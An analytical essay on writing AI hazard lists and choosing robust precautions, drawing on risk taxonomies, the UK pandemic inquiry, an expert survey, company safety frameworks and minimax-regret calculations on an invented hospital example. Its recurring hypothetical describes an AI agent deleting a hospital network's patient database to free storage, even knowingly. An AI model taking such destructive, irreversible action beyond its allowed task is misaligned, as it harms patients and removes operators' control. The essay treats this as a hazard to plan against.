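The wording of a hazard list affects what people prepare for, even when the list includes its known gaps and dissenting views. Suppose several hospitals share one computer network, and it fails for three weeks. Doctors can't open patients' records, laboratories can't send results, and ambulances have to drive to other towns. The cause could be criminals who used AI to break in and demand a ransom, a faulty update written by an AI coding tool, or an AI agent that deleted the patient database while freeing up storage. The effect on someone waiting for an operation is the same in all three cases.

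A committee can list this hazard by the AI system's capability, by the route to harm, by the consequence, or by what is vulnerable.

| List by | Entry for the hospitals | Surprises it tolerates | Surprises it doesn't tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system can break into hospital networks without human help | Who uses the system, and why | The harm needs no such ability: the coding tool and the storage agent were already inside |
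| Route to harm | Criminals use AI to break in and demand a ransom | Another victim, such as a water company | Any other cause |
| Consequence | Hospitals lose their patient records for weeks | Any cause, including one that has nothing to do with AI | Another kind of harm, such as records that stay available but show the wrong blood type |
| What is vulnerable | Several hospitals depend on one network | Any cause, and several kinds of harm | Harm to something nobody listed, such as the only laboratory that serves them |

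None of the four entries contains a date, so all of them survive a timing error. They differ in how useful they are when the prediction gets the kind of hazard wrong. Security staff can use the ransom entry to decide whom to keep out, but it is useless if the outage has another cause. The entry about lost records applies whatever the cause, but it mostly helps with recovery, since nobody can block a cause that the entry doesn't name. A committee that wants both prevention and recovery needs more than one kind of entry.

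### Sorting risks by cause and by harm

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorts them in two ways. Its causal taxonomy sorts risks by the route to harm, based on whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it happens before or after the AI system's release. A risk that is mixed or unclear on any of these points is classified as "other" on that point.

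The taxonomy classifies the ransom attack as caused by a human, intentional and occurring after release. The storage agent's deletion also occurs after release, but an AI system causes it. The harm counts as unintentional if the agent didn't expect to destroy the records. If the agent expected to destroy them and went ahead to free up space, the harm counts as intentional, even though nobody wanted to hurt the patients.

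The team began with a taxonomy that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016. It classified dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous and whether the cause was external (deliberate human action, human error or the environment) or internal. The team tried to classify a sample of risks this way, looked for those that didn't fit, revised the categories and tried another sample. After three rounds the categories stopped changing. The final version classifies the actor and the intention separately, so it can distinguish an AI system that causes harm by accident from one that expects to cause it.

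The second taxonomy, which sorts risks by type of hazard or harm, went through a similar process. It started from a list made for language models, which had no good place for failures of AI safety, security flaws in AI systems or reckless competition between developers. The final version has 24 categories.

About a fifth of the risks that the team could classify by cause went under "other" for who causes them. Without that option, the team would have had to force some 300 risks into a category that didn't suit them. The documents it drew on covered an average of only eight of the 24 categories, and only 7% mentioned risks from several AI agents interacting. Most of the documents therefore had no entry for anything like the OpenAI agents' message board.

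Slattery and colleagues found that causal categories were too broad to create a shared understanding on their own, so they built two taxonomies. They haven't yet tested whether outsiders would classify the same risk the same way. A committee that borrows the categories should run that test first, because two countries could otherwise agree on a word and mean different things by it.

### Preparing functions instead of responses to a named threat

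Emergency planners have the same problem with surprises. A town can't write a full plan for every possible flood, fire and chemical spill, but in nearly all of them somebody has to warn people, move them, treat the injured and keep in touch when the phones fail. In all-hazards planning, the town prepares for these shared tasks first, then adds short supplements for needs specific to one hazard, such as washing chemicals off people's skin. Despite the name, planners don't have to list every hazard.

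Military planners developed a similar method. In the 1990s the United States planned its forces largely around fighting two wars at once, with Iraq and North Korea as the standard opponents. In 2002 Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, set out an alternative called capabilities-based planning. A "capability" is something the defenders can do, such as moving troops to a distant coast within days. Planners list the tasks that forces may have to perform, then vary the assumptions about warning time, allies and enemy tactics widely to see where each set of forces fails. They choose within a fixed budget, because without one they would have no reason to leave any capability out.

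For the hospitals, the functions include noticing the failure, cutting off the affected machines, using paper records to treat patients and restoring the data. Planners would then test each function against causes that differ as much as possible. Offline copies of the records work well after a faulty update. After a break-in, staff first have to check the copies for the intruder's software. After the storage agent's deletion, the copies help only if the agent couldn't reach them too. A hospital that tested its copies only against faulty updates would miss the other two weaknesses.

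### The United Kingdom's plan for influenza

The Covid-19 pandemic tested a national hazard list of this kind. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad thought the United Kingdom was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The public inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

British officials described each type of emergency with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and they had two for infectious disease. In the influenza scenario, half the population fell ill and 750,000 people died. Officials raised that death toll to 820,000 in 2019. In the scenario for any other new disease, the death toll was 200 in two of the three assessments between 2014 and 2019 and at most 1,000 in the third. Neither scenario included a new disease that spread as easily as influenza.

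The health department had based the smaller scenario entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which was also caused by a coronavirus but spread much less. Its expert committee had called an event on that scale probable, but had warned that "no estimate of likelihood or impact" was possible for a larger one. The scenario included the committee's estimate but not its warning. Similarly, readers of the 2007 climate report remembered the figure of 59 centimetres but forgot the caveat about ice.

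Officials also made different assumptions in each scenario about what people could do. For a new disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. For influenza, they left countermeasures out of the scenario, and the 2011 national strategy stated that stopping the virus would almost certainly be impossible. The strategy planned for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. As a result, the country had contact tracing for small outbreaks but no plan to do it on the scale of a pandemic.

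Officials had thought the strategy would adapt to other diseases, and summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, told the inquiry that the British system used risk assessment to identify capabilities and then adapted them to events. In principle, this was close to capabilities-based planning, but officials had derived their pandemic capabilities from a single scenario, so they prepared only what that scenario required.

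Some of the preparation still helped. The influenza stockpile included masks and gloves, which are useful against many diseases, but also influenza drugs, which don't work against coronaviruses. Hallett found nothing wrong with the strategy's aims of limiting harm to health, society and the economy while keeping the public's trust. George Osborne, finance minister until 2016, defended years of spending cuts by arguing that sound public finances had allowed the government to support people during lockdown. Two experts on health inequality told the inquiry that the country had entered the pandemic with depleted public services. Both points may be true, since money and spare hospital beds each help in many kinds of emergency.

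The plan for handling the disease itself did not carry over, and ministers virtually abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived. They had no system ready for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. Nobody had planned a lockdown or decided what one should achieve, and the finance ministry had no plan for the economic side of a pandemic.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that preparing for the wrong virus was a smaller mistake than assuming that nobody could stop the spread. Hancock had been in charge of the strategy for a year and a half and had an interest in blaming its doctrine, but his argument is still a good one. A serious plan to suppress influenza would have required testing, tracing and quarantine, much of which would have helped against a coronavirus. The description of the hazard had included a guess about what people could do about it, and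 that guess caused much of the harm.

Hallett recommended replacing the single worst case with a wider range of scenarios, and said assessments should also consider prevention, how one emergency can set off another, the effects on vulnerable people and what the country can actually do. Hallett wanted planners to give less weight to likelihood, because unlikely events also need plans. Hammond objected that the planning unit didn't have enough staff to work through many pandemic scenarios.

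Despite that drawback, a few scenarios can cover many possibilities if planners choose ones that differ. Hallett suggested varying the traits of the disease, such as how it spreads and whether it kills 0.01% or 10% of those infected, and setting out possible responses for each combination. One more scenario, a coronavirus that spreads like influenza, would have exposed the gap in the British plans. An AI committee could likewise vary how many systems fail at once, how much warning people get and whether anyone can switch the AI off.

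Inquiries have the benefit of hindsight, and nobody can know how many lives a broader plan would have saved. Experts throughout the West had advised that influenza was the greatest danger, and Hallett agrees that it still is. But the SARS and MERS coronavirus outbreaks had made a larger one foreseeable, and the government's chief scientist had told the prime minister in 2013 that the risk assessment did too little to guide prevention. By 2022 the national assessment contained more general pandemic scenarios, and the UK government has since reported that it is having more outsiders challenge its risk assessment.

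### What 272 experts agreed on

A committee can't list everything, so it also has to decide which entries deserve most attention. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put that question to 272 experts from 37 countries, using the repository's 24 categories. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. The three rounds ran monthly from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

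For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once assuming nobody takes new precautions and once assuming people take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. They also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors and seven groups of people and organisations were, and how much responsibility each group had for dealing with the risk.

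Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe. AI systems with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed above 5%. The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

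The percentages need careful interpretation because a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is a far lower bar. The panelists were AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and may be more worried than other experts. They also rated only the risks they knew well.

Saeri and colleagues counted a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched it exactly. Of the ratings with a median answer of "extremely vulnerable", 81% passed this test, compared with only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of the difference, since anyone who would have given a rating higher than "extremely" still had to choose it.

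The researchers set no such test for severity, and the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. When they chose their three greatest concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of their lists. The experts could often agree on who would be hurt without agreeing on the chance of disaster, so a committee may find it easier to start with who and what is vulnerable. More evidence could settle many of the remaining disputes about vulnerability, but disputes about responsibility are harder because they concern who ought to act.

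The study also shows how a list of causes splits one event across categories. The ransom attack on the hospitals belongs under cyberattacks, the faulty update under AI that lacks robustness, and the agent's deletion perhaps under AI that pursues its own goals. A health minister can't add up the three figures to find the danger to hospitals, because the categories overlap and each covers every sector. The ratings by sector are more useful to the minister because they show which risks matter in health care. The MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many sectors face overlapping risks, so hospitals and banks could probably share some preparations.

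### Closed lists in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies mostly list hazards by capability. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve published safety frameworks, which explain how they intend to prevent catastrophes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria, mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%.

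Nine of the twelve companies monitored only two to four types of risk, usually some combination of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most didn't explain why they left out other types. None committed to a process for discovering new types of risk before release. On that criterion, nine companies scored zero and the other three scored no more than 10%.

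If every hospital in a country used the same AI coding tool, the tool might give all of them the same faulty update on the same night. A company whose list of hazards includes cyberattacks would test whether its model could attack the hospitals, but nothing on the list would lead it to test for the faulty update.

A rule for adding risks can help with this. Meta's framework includes regular workshops where outside experts can propose new types of risk, and the company promises to design tests for the new scenarios. Somebody at such a workshop could raise the faulty update. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for this, while ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. They also found that Meta's process starts only when a model can carry out a harmful scenario from start to finish, so it could miss a model that only contributes to one. The coding tool might never trigger the process,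 because the hospitals' own staff install the update.

In an early version of its framework, OpenAI called its list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and assigned staff to look for new ones, but the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed no longer included this commitment. They scored only what the companies had promised in these documents, so a company may be looking for new risks without having said so. Some of the documents have since changed, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026.

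A committee may worry that an open list will grow until nobody reads it. The AI Risk Repository has avoided this by accepting suggestions from anyone and filtering them. Its team reviews proposals twice a year and accepted nine of the 78 documents suggested between March and December 2025. A committee maintaining a consensus on AI hazards could accept and filter reports of actual incidents in the same way. If several reports fit no existing entry, the committee would have to add one or change the categories.

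### Are broad entries too vague to act on?

Sceptics of broad categories can find support in the British pandemic inquiry. In 2014 the Welsh government's risk register named pandemic influenza. By 2019 it used the phrase "disruption event" for every kind of emergency and didn't address pandemic influenza or its countermeasures. The head of the Welsh civil service later admitted that the risks had been "too generalised" and had probably given false comfort. National guidance on protecting vulnerable people had a similar fault. It defined them as those "less able to help themselves" in an emergency, which is too vague for a council to identify who needs help.

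Entries such as "disruption event" didn't specify the cause, what to protect, what to do or how much of it to do. An entry can leave the cause open and still specify the rest. One example is "every hospital can treat emergency patients for three days without its network", which an inspector can check by switching off the network during a drill.

Prevention does need named causes, because different causes call for different precautions. Hospitals can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it at one site first, but that won't stop a ransom gang. A good entry lists the known causes under the hazard and leaves room for others. An entry for the hospitals might look like the one below. Its figures are invented, and the hospitals' own staff would have to set the real ones.

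| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Hospitals lose access to their patient records |
| Who and what is vulnerable | Hospitals on a shared network, their patients and the local ambulance service |
| Known routes | Ransom attack; faulty update; AI agent with too much access; cause unknown |
| Prevention | Fix known security flaws; try updates at one hospital first; let no AI agent delete records without approval |
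| Recovery | Treat emergency patients for three days without the network; restore records from offline copies within a week |
| Range to test | One hospital or all of them; an hour's warning or none; copies intact or damaged |
| Not assessed | Records that stay available but contain errors |

Hospitals should hold a separate outage drill in which staff aren't told the cause. On the first morning of a real outage, staff probably won't know whether a criminal, a software update or an AI agent caused it. If their instructions start with "in the event of a cyberattack", they may wait for someone to confirm an attack before they take out the paper forms.

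## Comparing measures across many possible futures

Few hospitals could pay for every precaution in an entry like that one, so most would have to choose among them. People who disagree about what will happen can still compare measures by testing each one in many different futures to see where it does badly. The best-known method for this is Robust Decision Making, developed at RAND. Robert Lempert, who helped develop it, explains it in a chapter of *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019). A robust measure does acceptably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

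Lempert also refers to "predict, then act" as "agree-on-assumptions". In the alternative, "agree-on-decisions", the parties start with a proposal, look for futures in which it fails, and only then discuss how likely those futures are.

The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer models of war. In April 1982, as a British task force sailed to the Falkland Islands to fight Argentine forces, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models gave insight, not predictions. Lempert thinks the sceptics asked for the wrong thing. The British needed to decide which forces to bring and how to use them, and a model that can't forecast a war may still help with that. Analysts have since used the method mostly for water and climate policy, and a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, proposes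 similar methods for AI governance.

### Testing a plan until it fails

In an early study published in 2000, Robalino and Lempert went through all the steps to find out whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise low-carbon technology.

The analysis began with a list of aims, options and uncertainties, and a model to connect them. The aims were economic output and lower emissions, and the options were a tax, a subsidy, both or neither. The model simulated many businesses choosing between energy technologies. It had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly a technology gets cheaper as more people use it.

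Robalino and Lempert next ran each option through many futures, where a "future" is one set of values for the 30 inputs. A computer searched for sets that differed as much as possible but still reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. It found 1,611, and mid-century emissions differed between them by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two options, which Robalino and Lempert could therefore drop without deciding which future was likely.

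The third step was to find the conditions under which each remaining option fails. Five of the 30 inputs mattered most. The tax alone did best if new technology spread easily and climate change did little damage, and the combination did best otherwise.

When the results are more complicated, analysts use software to find these conditions, a technique called scenario discovery. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes its use on urban water supply in southern California. From 24 strategies, tested against 16 uncertain inputs, the analysts started with the one that looked best under the state's projections of demand. They counted it as failing in any future where another strategy beat it on cost by more than a set margin. Using only three of the 16 inputs, the software identified two groups of conditions that together contained 75% of the failures. In one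 group the region built too much, and in the other it built too little. This simple description loses some accuracy, since it misses the remaining failures and nearly four in ten of the futures it covers weren't failures.

Once the analysts know where a plan fails, they may add a part that deals with the failure, or a rule for changing course later, and then test the plan again. Robalino and Lempert's subsidy, for example, ended once the technology had either caught on or failed. Robalino and Lempert also had a computer search for futures that would overturn their conclusion, by varying inputs they hadn't yet varied. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

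Finally, the analysts show the trade-offs. Robalino and Lempert plotted the probability of severe climate damage against the probability that technology spreads with difficulty, and marked where each option was better. The combination was only slightly worse where the tax alone was better, and much better elsewhere. If aims conflict, there may be no single best option. Helgeson's example is a group of reservoirs in Vietnam that generate electricity, supply farms with water and protect Hanoi from floods. Analysts there discarded every operating plan that another plan beat on every aim, and officials still had to choose from the shortlist that remained.

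Helgeson thinks this is typical, and that such methods mainly help people set up a decision well. It is unclear how much they improve the outcome. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, point out that the method is too new for anyone to have seen the long-run results of using it, and that existing evaluations cover how people use and perceive the tools. The method can also be expensive, because somebody has to build the model. For many AI hazards, nobody has a model that the parties would trust, so a committee would probably have to start with a small table and its members' own estimates.

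### Regret and expected loss

To fill in such a table, the committee needs a loss for each option in each future. Let *L*(*a*, *s*) be the loss from option *a* in future *s*, and *p*(*s*) the probability of that future. The expected loss of an option is its average loss, weighted by probability:

*E*(*a*) = sum over all *s* of *p*(*s*) × *L*(*a*, *s*)

The regret of an option is its gap to the best one in the same future:

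*R*(*a*, *s*) = *L*(*a*, *s*) − the smallest loss that any option has in *s*

Under the minimax regret rule, the committee finds each option's largest regret across all the futures and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Leonard Savage introduced the rule in 1951 for people who can't assign probabilities at all, according to *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021).

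The two approaches differ mainly in that one takes an average and the other takes a maximum. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) shows that a planner who minimises *expected* regret makes the same choice as one who minimises expected loss. This is because regret is an option's loss minus the lowest loss possible in that future, and the amount subtracted is the same for every option.

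In this invented example, a group of hospitals expects criminals to use AI for a ransom attack, but doesn't know when the attack will come or whether the real hazard will be something else. Option A is a specific safeguard against the attack, built slowly. Option B is the same safeguard built immediately, which costs more and leaves the hospitals with older equipment if the attack comes late. Option C is a general capacity to detect and respond to trouble, whatever the cause. The losses are in millions of pounds and include the cost of the measure, and the regrets are in brackets.

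| Option (invented figures) | Early, foreseen kind | Early, unforeseen | Late, foreseen kind | Late, unforeseen | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: specific safeguard, built slowly | 90 (70) | 95 (45) | 15 (0) | 95 (50) | 70 |
| B: same safeguard, built at once | 20 (0) | 100 (50) | 30 (15) | 100 (55) | 55 |
| C: general detection and response | 45 (25) | 50 (0) | 40 (25) | 45 (0) | 25 |

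If the foreseen attack comes early, the smallest loss is B's 20, so A's regret is 90 − 20 = 70. C has the smallest maximum regret. It is never the best option against the foreseen attack, but its loss is never more than 25 above the best option's.

The hospitals could instead compare the largest loss of each option, and they would again choose C. But this rule can go badly wrong. Suppose we add a fifth future, a disaster in which A loses 200, B loses 201 and C loses 205. The largest loss is now smallest for A, so the hospitals would choose A, which saves 5 in the disaster but loses far more than C in most of the other futures. Under minimax regret they would still choose C, because its regret in the disaster is only 5. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on small problems with random costs, where choosing by regret lowered the average cost by about 4%. This gain is modest and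 may not hold for real problems, which aren't random.

### Agreeing without agreeing on the date

Let *q* be the probability that the hazard is of the foreseen kind, and assume that *q* is the same whether the hazard comes early or late.

If the hazard comes early, the main alternative to C is B. C loses 25 more than B if the hazard is the foreseen one (45 against 20) and 50 less if it isn't (50 against 100). C therefore has the lower expected loss when 50 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 25 × *q*, that is, when *q* is below 2/3. If the hazard comes late, the main alternative is A. C again loses 25 more if the hazard is the foreseen one (40 against 15) and 50 less if it isn't (45 against 95), so the threshold is also 2/3. Whenever *q* is below 2/3, C also does better than the remaining option, which is A if the hazard comes early and B if it comes late.

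So when *q* is below 2/3, C is the best choice at either date, and for any mixture of the two. One doctor may be certain that the attack will come next year, and another that it won't come for twenty years. They can both vote for C, even if they disagree about *q*, as long as each thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the hazard will be something nobody foresaw. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that conclusions based on weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while those that need strong assumptions tend to divide people. Assuming that we may well be wrong about the kind of hazard is much weaker than assuming a date.

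Above the threshold the date matters again. These are the expected losses at *q* = 0.75:

| Option | If early | If late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 91.25 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 47.5 |
| C | 46.25 | 41.25 |

Someone who is sure the hazard will come early should now choose B, and someone who is sure it will come late should choose A. C is second-best at both dates, so it is still the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of an early hazard between about 12% and 50%. Once *q* is above roughly 81%, C isn't the best choice whatever someone believes about timing.

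The result also depends on *q* being the same at both dates, but people probably foresee next year's hazards better than those twenty years away. If *q* were 80% for an early hazard and 50% for a late one, B would be best for the early hazard and C for the late one, so the doctors would have to argue about dates after all.

### How an unwanted option can change the ranking

Minimax regret has the well-known flaw that adding an option can reverse the ranking of existing ones. Suppose someone proposes option D, a research project that helps only against a late, unforeseen hazard. Its losses in the four futures are 100, 100, 100 and 10. The smallest loss in the last future falls from 45 to 10, so the regrets of A, B and C there all rise by 35. A's maximum regret goes from 70 to 85 and B's from 55 to 90. B used to rank above A and now ranks below it, although the losses of both are unchanged.

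C still wins, with a maximum regret of 35. But if the hospitals can't afford C and have only A and B to choose from, they would choose B, which has a maximum regret of 15, against 70 for A. Adding D raises B's maximum regret to 90 and puts it last, behind A and D, which tie on 85. Anderson and Zachary warn that bidders for public contracts could exploit this. A company selling A could get someone to propose D just to lower B's ranking.

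Decision theorists say that the rule violates the "independence of irrelevant alternatives". *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) quotes an objection by the statistician Herman Chernoff, who felt that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Manski replies that the violation isn't a sound reason to dismiss the rule, because it doesn't lead anyone to choose a dominated option, meaning one for which another option does at least as well in every future and better in some. That is a good answer for a single planner, but it is less reassuring for a committee whose members have rival interests, since they have a motive to propose options like D.

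*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition, under which a new option can't affect the choice among the old ones if, in every future, one of the old options is still among the best. D has an effect only because it beats every old option in the last future. To limit such effects, committee members need to check whether anyone would really carry out a new option that beats the old ones in some future, and whether its low loss there is believable.

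Mogensen and Thorstad would instead set a fixed limit on acceptable loss and count the futures in which each option stays within it. With a limit of 50, C passes in all four futures, B in two and A in one, and adding D changes none of those counts. They also think a fixed limit suits catastrophes better than regret does. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, regret would be zero, but it would still be a catastrophe.

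However, the ranking then depends heavily on the limit. If the hospitals can bear a loss of only 30, B passes in two futures, A in one and C in none, so C, which looked the most robust, now looks the least robust. The parties should agree on the limit before they see the results, or each will argue for a limit that favours its own option.

### Who picks the futures?

A committee that doesn't assign probabilities must still decide which futures to consider. If the hospitals leave out the two unforeseen futures, B has a maximum regret of 15 and C has 25, so they would choose B. Anderson and Zachary say that planners who use these rules often replace an arbitrary set of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of scenarios. A decision rule could not have filled the gap in Britain's pandemic scenarios.

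Even a good set of futures can become difficult to revise. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes how the US armed services negotiate the scenarios they use for planning. The process takes so much time and so many resources that nobody wants to change the list once everyone has approved it. A new scenario might also make one service's programme look bad and cause a dispute. The uncertainties left off the list then drop out of the discussion, although the scenarios were supposed to keep people thinking about them.

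Lempert includes futures that match each group's view of the world, then has a computer search for others that would overturn the result. A committee without a computer model could let each party add a future that the rest can't veto. However, a new future can raise an option's maximum regret but never lower it, so a member who dislikes C could try to worsen C's ranking by inventing an absurd future in which C does terribly and B does well. The other members should be able to attach a note explaining why they find that future implausible, and the committee should publish the ranking both with and without that future.

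The plan that analysts start with can also bias the comparison. In scenario discovery, they look for the conditions under which one plan fails, then compare the other plans under those conditions. Helgeson mentions the usual reply, which is to repeat the exercise starting from a different plan. That should help, though it takes longer and leaves the committee with several analyses of the same problem.

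### Surprises that nobody modelled

In the invented example, two columns are for hazards that nobody foresaw, but C's losses in those columns, 50 and 45, are still somebody's estimates, and it is hard to know how well a general capacity will work against something nobody has imagined. If those losses were 75 and 70, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, and some of the people who had agreed on C would no longer agree on it.

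People can't put a future in the table if it hasn't occurred to them, a problem philosophers call unawareness. The repeated rounds of testing and amending reduce it, as Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge, but never eliminate it. They consider the argument that an option that does well in every known future is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, but they aren't sure whether they accept it. The argument seems reasonable only if the known futures differ widely.

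*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) assumes that experts and decision-makers are "sure to be surprised" and recommends continued learning. The hospitals could do this by using their outage drills to check C's figures. The drills would be better evidence than a guess, but they would probably make C look somewhat better than it is, because the organisers can only include causes of outages they have thought of.

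### Is the rule too cautious?

Bonanno describes minimax regret as extremely pessimistic, because only the largest regret counts. Suppose the hospitals have good evidence that the attack will come early and that *q* is 90%. B then has an expected loss of 28 and C of 45.5, so choosing C would add 17.5 to their expected loss. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, Lempert and the other developers of Robust Decision Making accept that people should maximise expected value when risks are well defined, and recommend robustness for deep uncertainty.

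Choosing by regret is also less pessimistic than choosing by the worst outcome alone, which *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls intentionally "ultra-conservative". Regret can come from spending too much as well as too little, and an option with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every future, including the good ones.

Sceptics about AI risk may object that all four futures in the example contain a hazard, and want a fifth in which nothing happens and the only loss is the price of the measure. Minimax regret would still favour C. Its lowest loss in the original four futures is 40, which includes its price, so its regret in the fifth can't exceed 40. This is below the 55 for B and the 70 for A. But someone who thinks the fifth future is by far the most likely could reject all three options on expected loss, and minimax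 regret gives them no reason to change their mind.

Bonanno also describes a milder rule, which scores each option by a weighted average of its largest and smallest regret. In the original table, this gives the same ranking as using the largest regret alone. Each of the three options is the best one in at least one future, so its smallest regret is zero, and the weighting shrinks all three maximums in the same proportion.

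### Do probabilities come back in?

The most serious philosophical objection is that robustness depends on unstated probabilities. People often say that a robust option does well in *most* futures, but if they count each future equally, they are in effect treating them all as equally likely.

The hospitals' table shows how much this can matter. If we give the four futures equal weight, the average loss is 73.75 for A, 62.5 for B and 45 for C. Now suppose an analyst splits each of the two foreseen futures into five versions, perhaps for five different criminal gangs, without changing any losses. With equal weight on the resulting twelve futures, the average loss is 37.5 for B and about 43.3 for C. Nobody has learned anything new, but B now wins because the split raised *q* from 50% to 83%.

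Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a possible defence for analysts who count probability distributions instead of futures. The defence is that if the evidence doesn't single out one distribution as correct, a measure of how many distributions favour an option isn't a probability, because it doesn't describe the chance that any of them is correct. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, and they recognise that it doesn't work for futures, since exactly one future will happen.

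Minimax regret avoids the counting problem, because five copies of a future have the same maximum regret as one. But the committee still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgement of probability. Computer studies involve a similar judgement. Helgeson notes that experts set the upper and lower limits of each uncertain input, and that inputs with wider limits tend to have more influence on which conditions the software picks out. An expert who widens a range may therefore change the result without mentioning a probability.

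It seems best to admit that the comparison still needs probabilities, and to ask for as few as possible, as late as possible. Helgeson describes a simplified study of Boston's water supply that did this. The analysts worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would leave the reservoirs unable to meet demand in more than one year in twenty. A single line on a chart separated these "too dry" combinations from the "wet enough" ones. Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely the region was to end up on the dry side, which is far easier to do credibly than making a detailed forecast. The drawback is that "too dry" doesn't distinguish a slight shortage from a severe one.

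The hospitals can use the 2/3 threshold in the same way. Each party only has to say whether it puts the chance of the foreseen hazard above or below 2/3, rather than give a probability for each of the four futures. The committee writes the answers next to the losses that produced the threshold. A doctor at 60% and a doctor at 10% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both are below the threshold. A doctor at 90% has a reason to vote against C that everyone can see.

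## Which AI measures hold up across futures and where they conflict

Governments face the hospitals' problem on a larger scale, and several researchers have sorted AI policies by how well they work when predictions are wrong. These researchers look for no-regret measures, which they expect to be worth taking in every future they consider. A no-regret measure can still have regret in the sense used for the hospitals, because another measure might have done better.

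Narayanan and Kapoor set out a list of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. They admit that AI may not follow the same path, so they want policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions are wrong.

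Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can work out an AI system's risks before anyone has used it. Making companies pay for harm afterwards works better, but it is often unclear what caused the harm, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from a shock, including one nobody foresaw. They divide resilience measures into four groups.

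| Group | Measures | When they help |
|---|---|---|
| Society in general | Protect the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy | In any future |
| Groundwork for defence and policy | Fund research on AI risks; require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems; bring technical experts into government; cooperate internationally; teach the public about AI; build trust among people who work on AI | In any future |
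| Direct protections | Set up early-warning systems; build defences against known AI risks; encourage defenders to use AI; protect researchers and whistleblowers; require reports of incidents | In any future |
| Competition and wide access | Release models openly; make AI widely available for defence; have several regulators instead of one | If AI develops like earlier technologies, but they could make a superintelligence harder to control |

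Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on everything except the last group. They think governments should pursue that group too, but cautiously, and be ready to change course.

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues sorts policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a technical approach that nobody uses today. For governments, these are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. For AI companies, they are safety research and evaluation. All of these build skills and institutions, so they keep their value if the technology changes.

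Other policies make sense only if powerful AI arrives on a particular schedule. Governments that impose strict safety requirements in the near term are assuming that it will come soon, while those that wait and see on jobs are assuming that it will come late. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state these assumptions openly and reconsider them as evidence arrives. They also suggest different timing for each field. Governments should adjust security measures when a model first shows a dangerous ability, even if the model isn't on sale yet. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. Help for workers can follow visible changes in jobs and wages, but governments need to set up unemployment insurance and retraining beforehand, because that takes years of legislation and administration.

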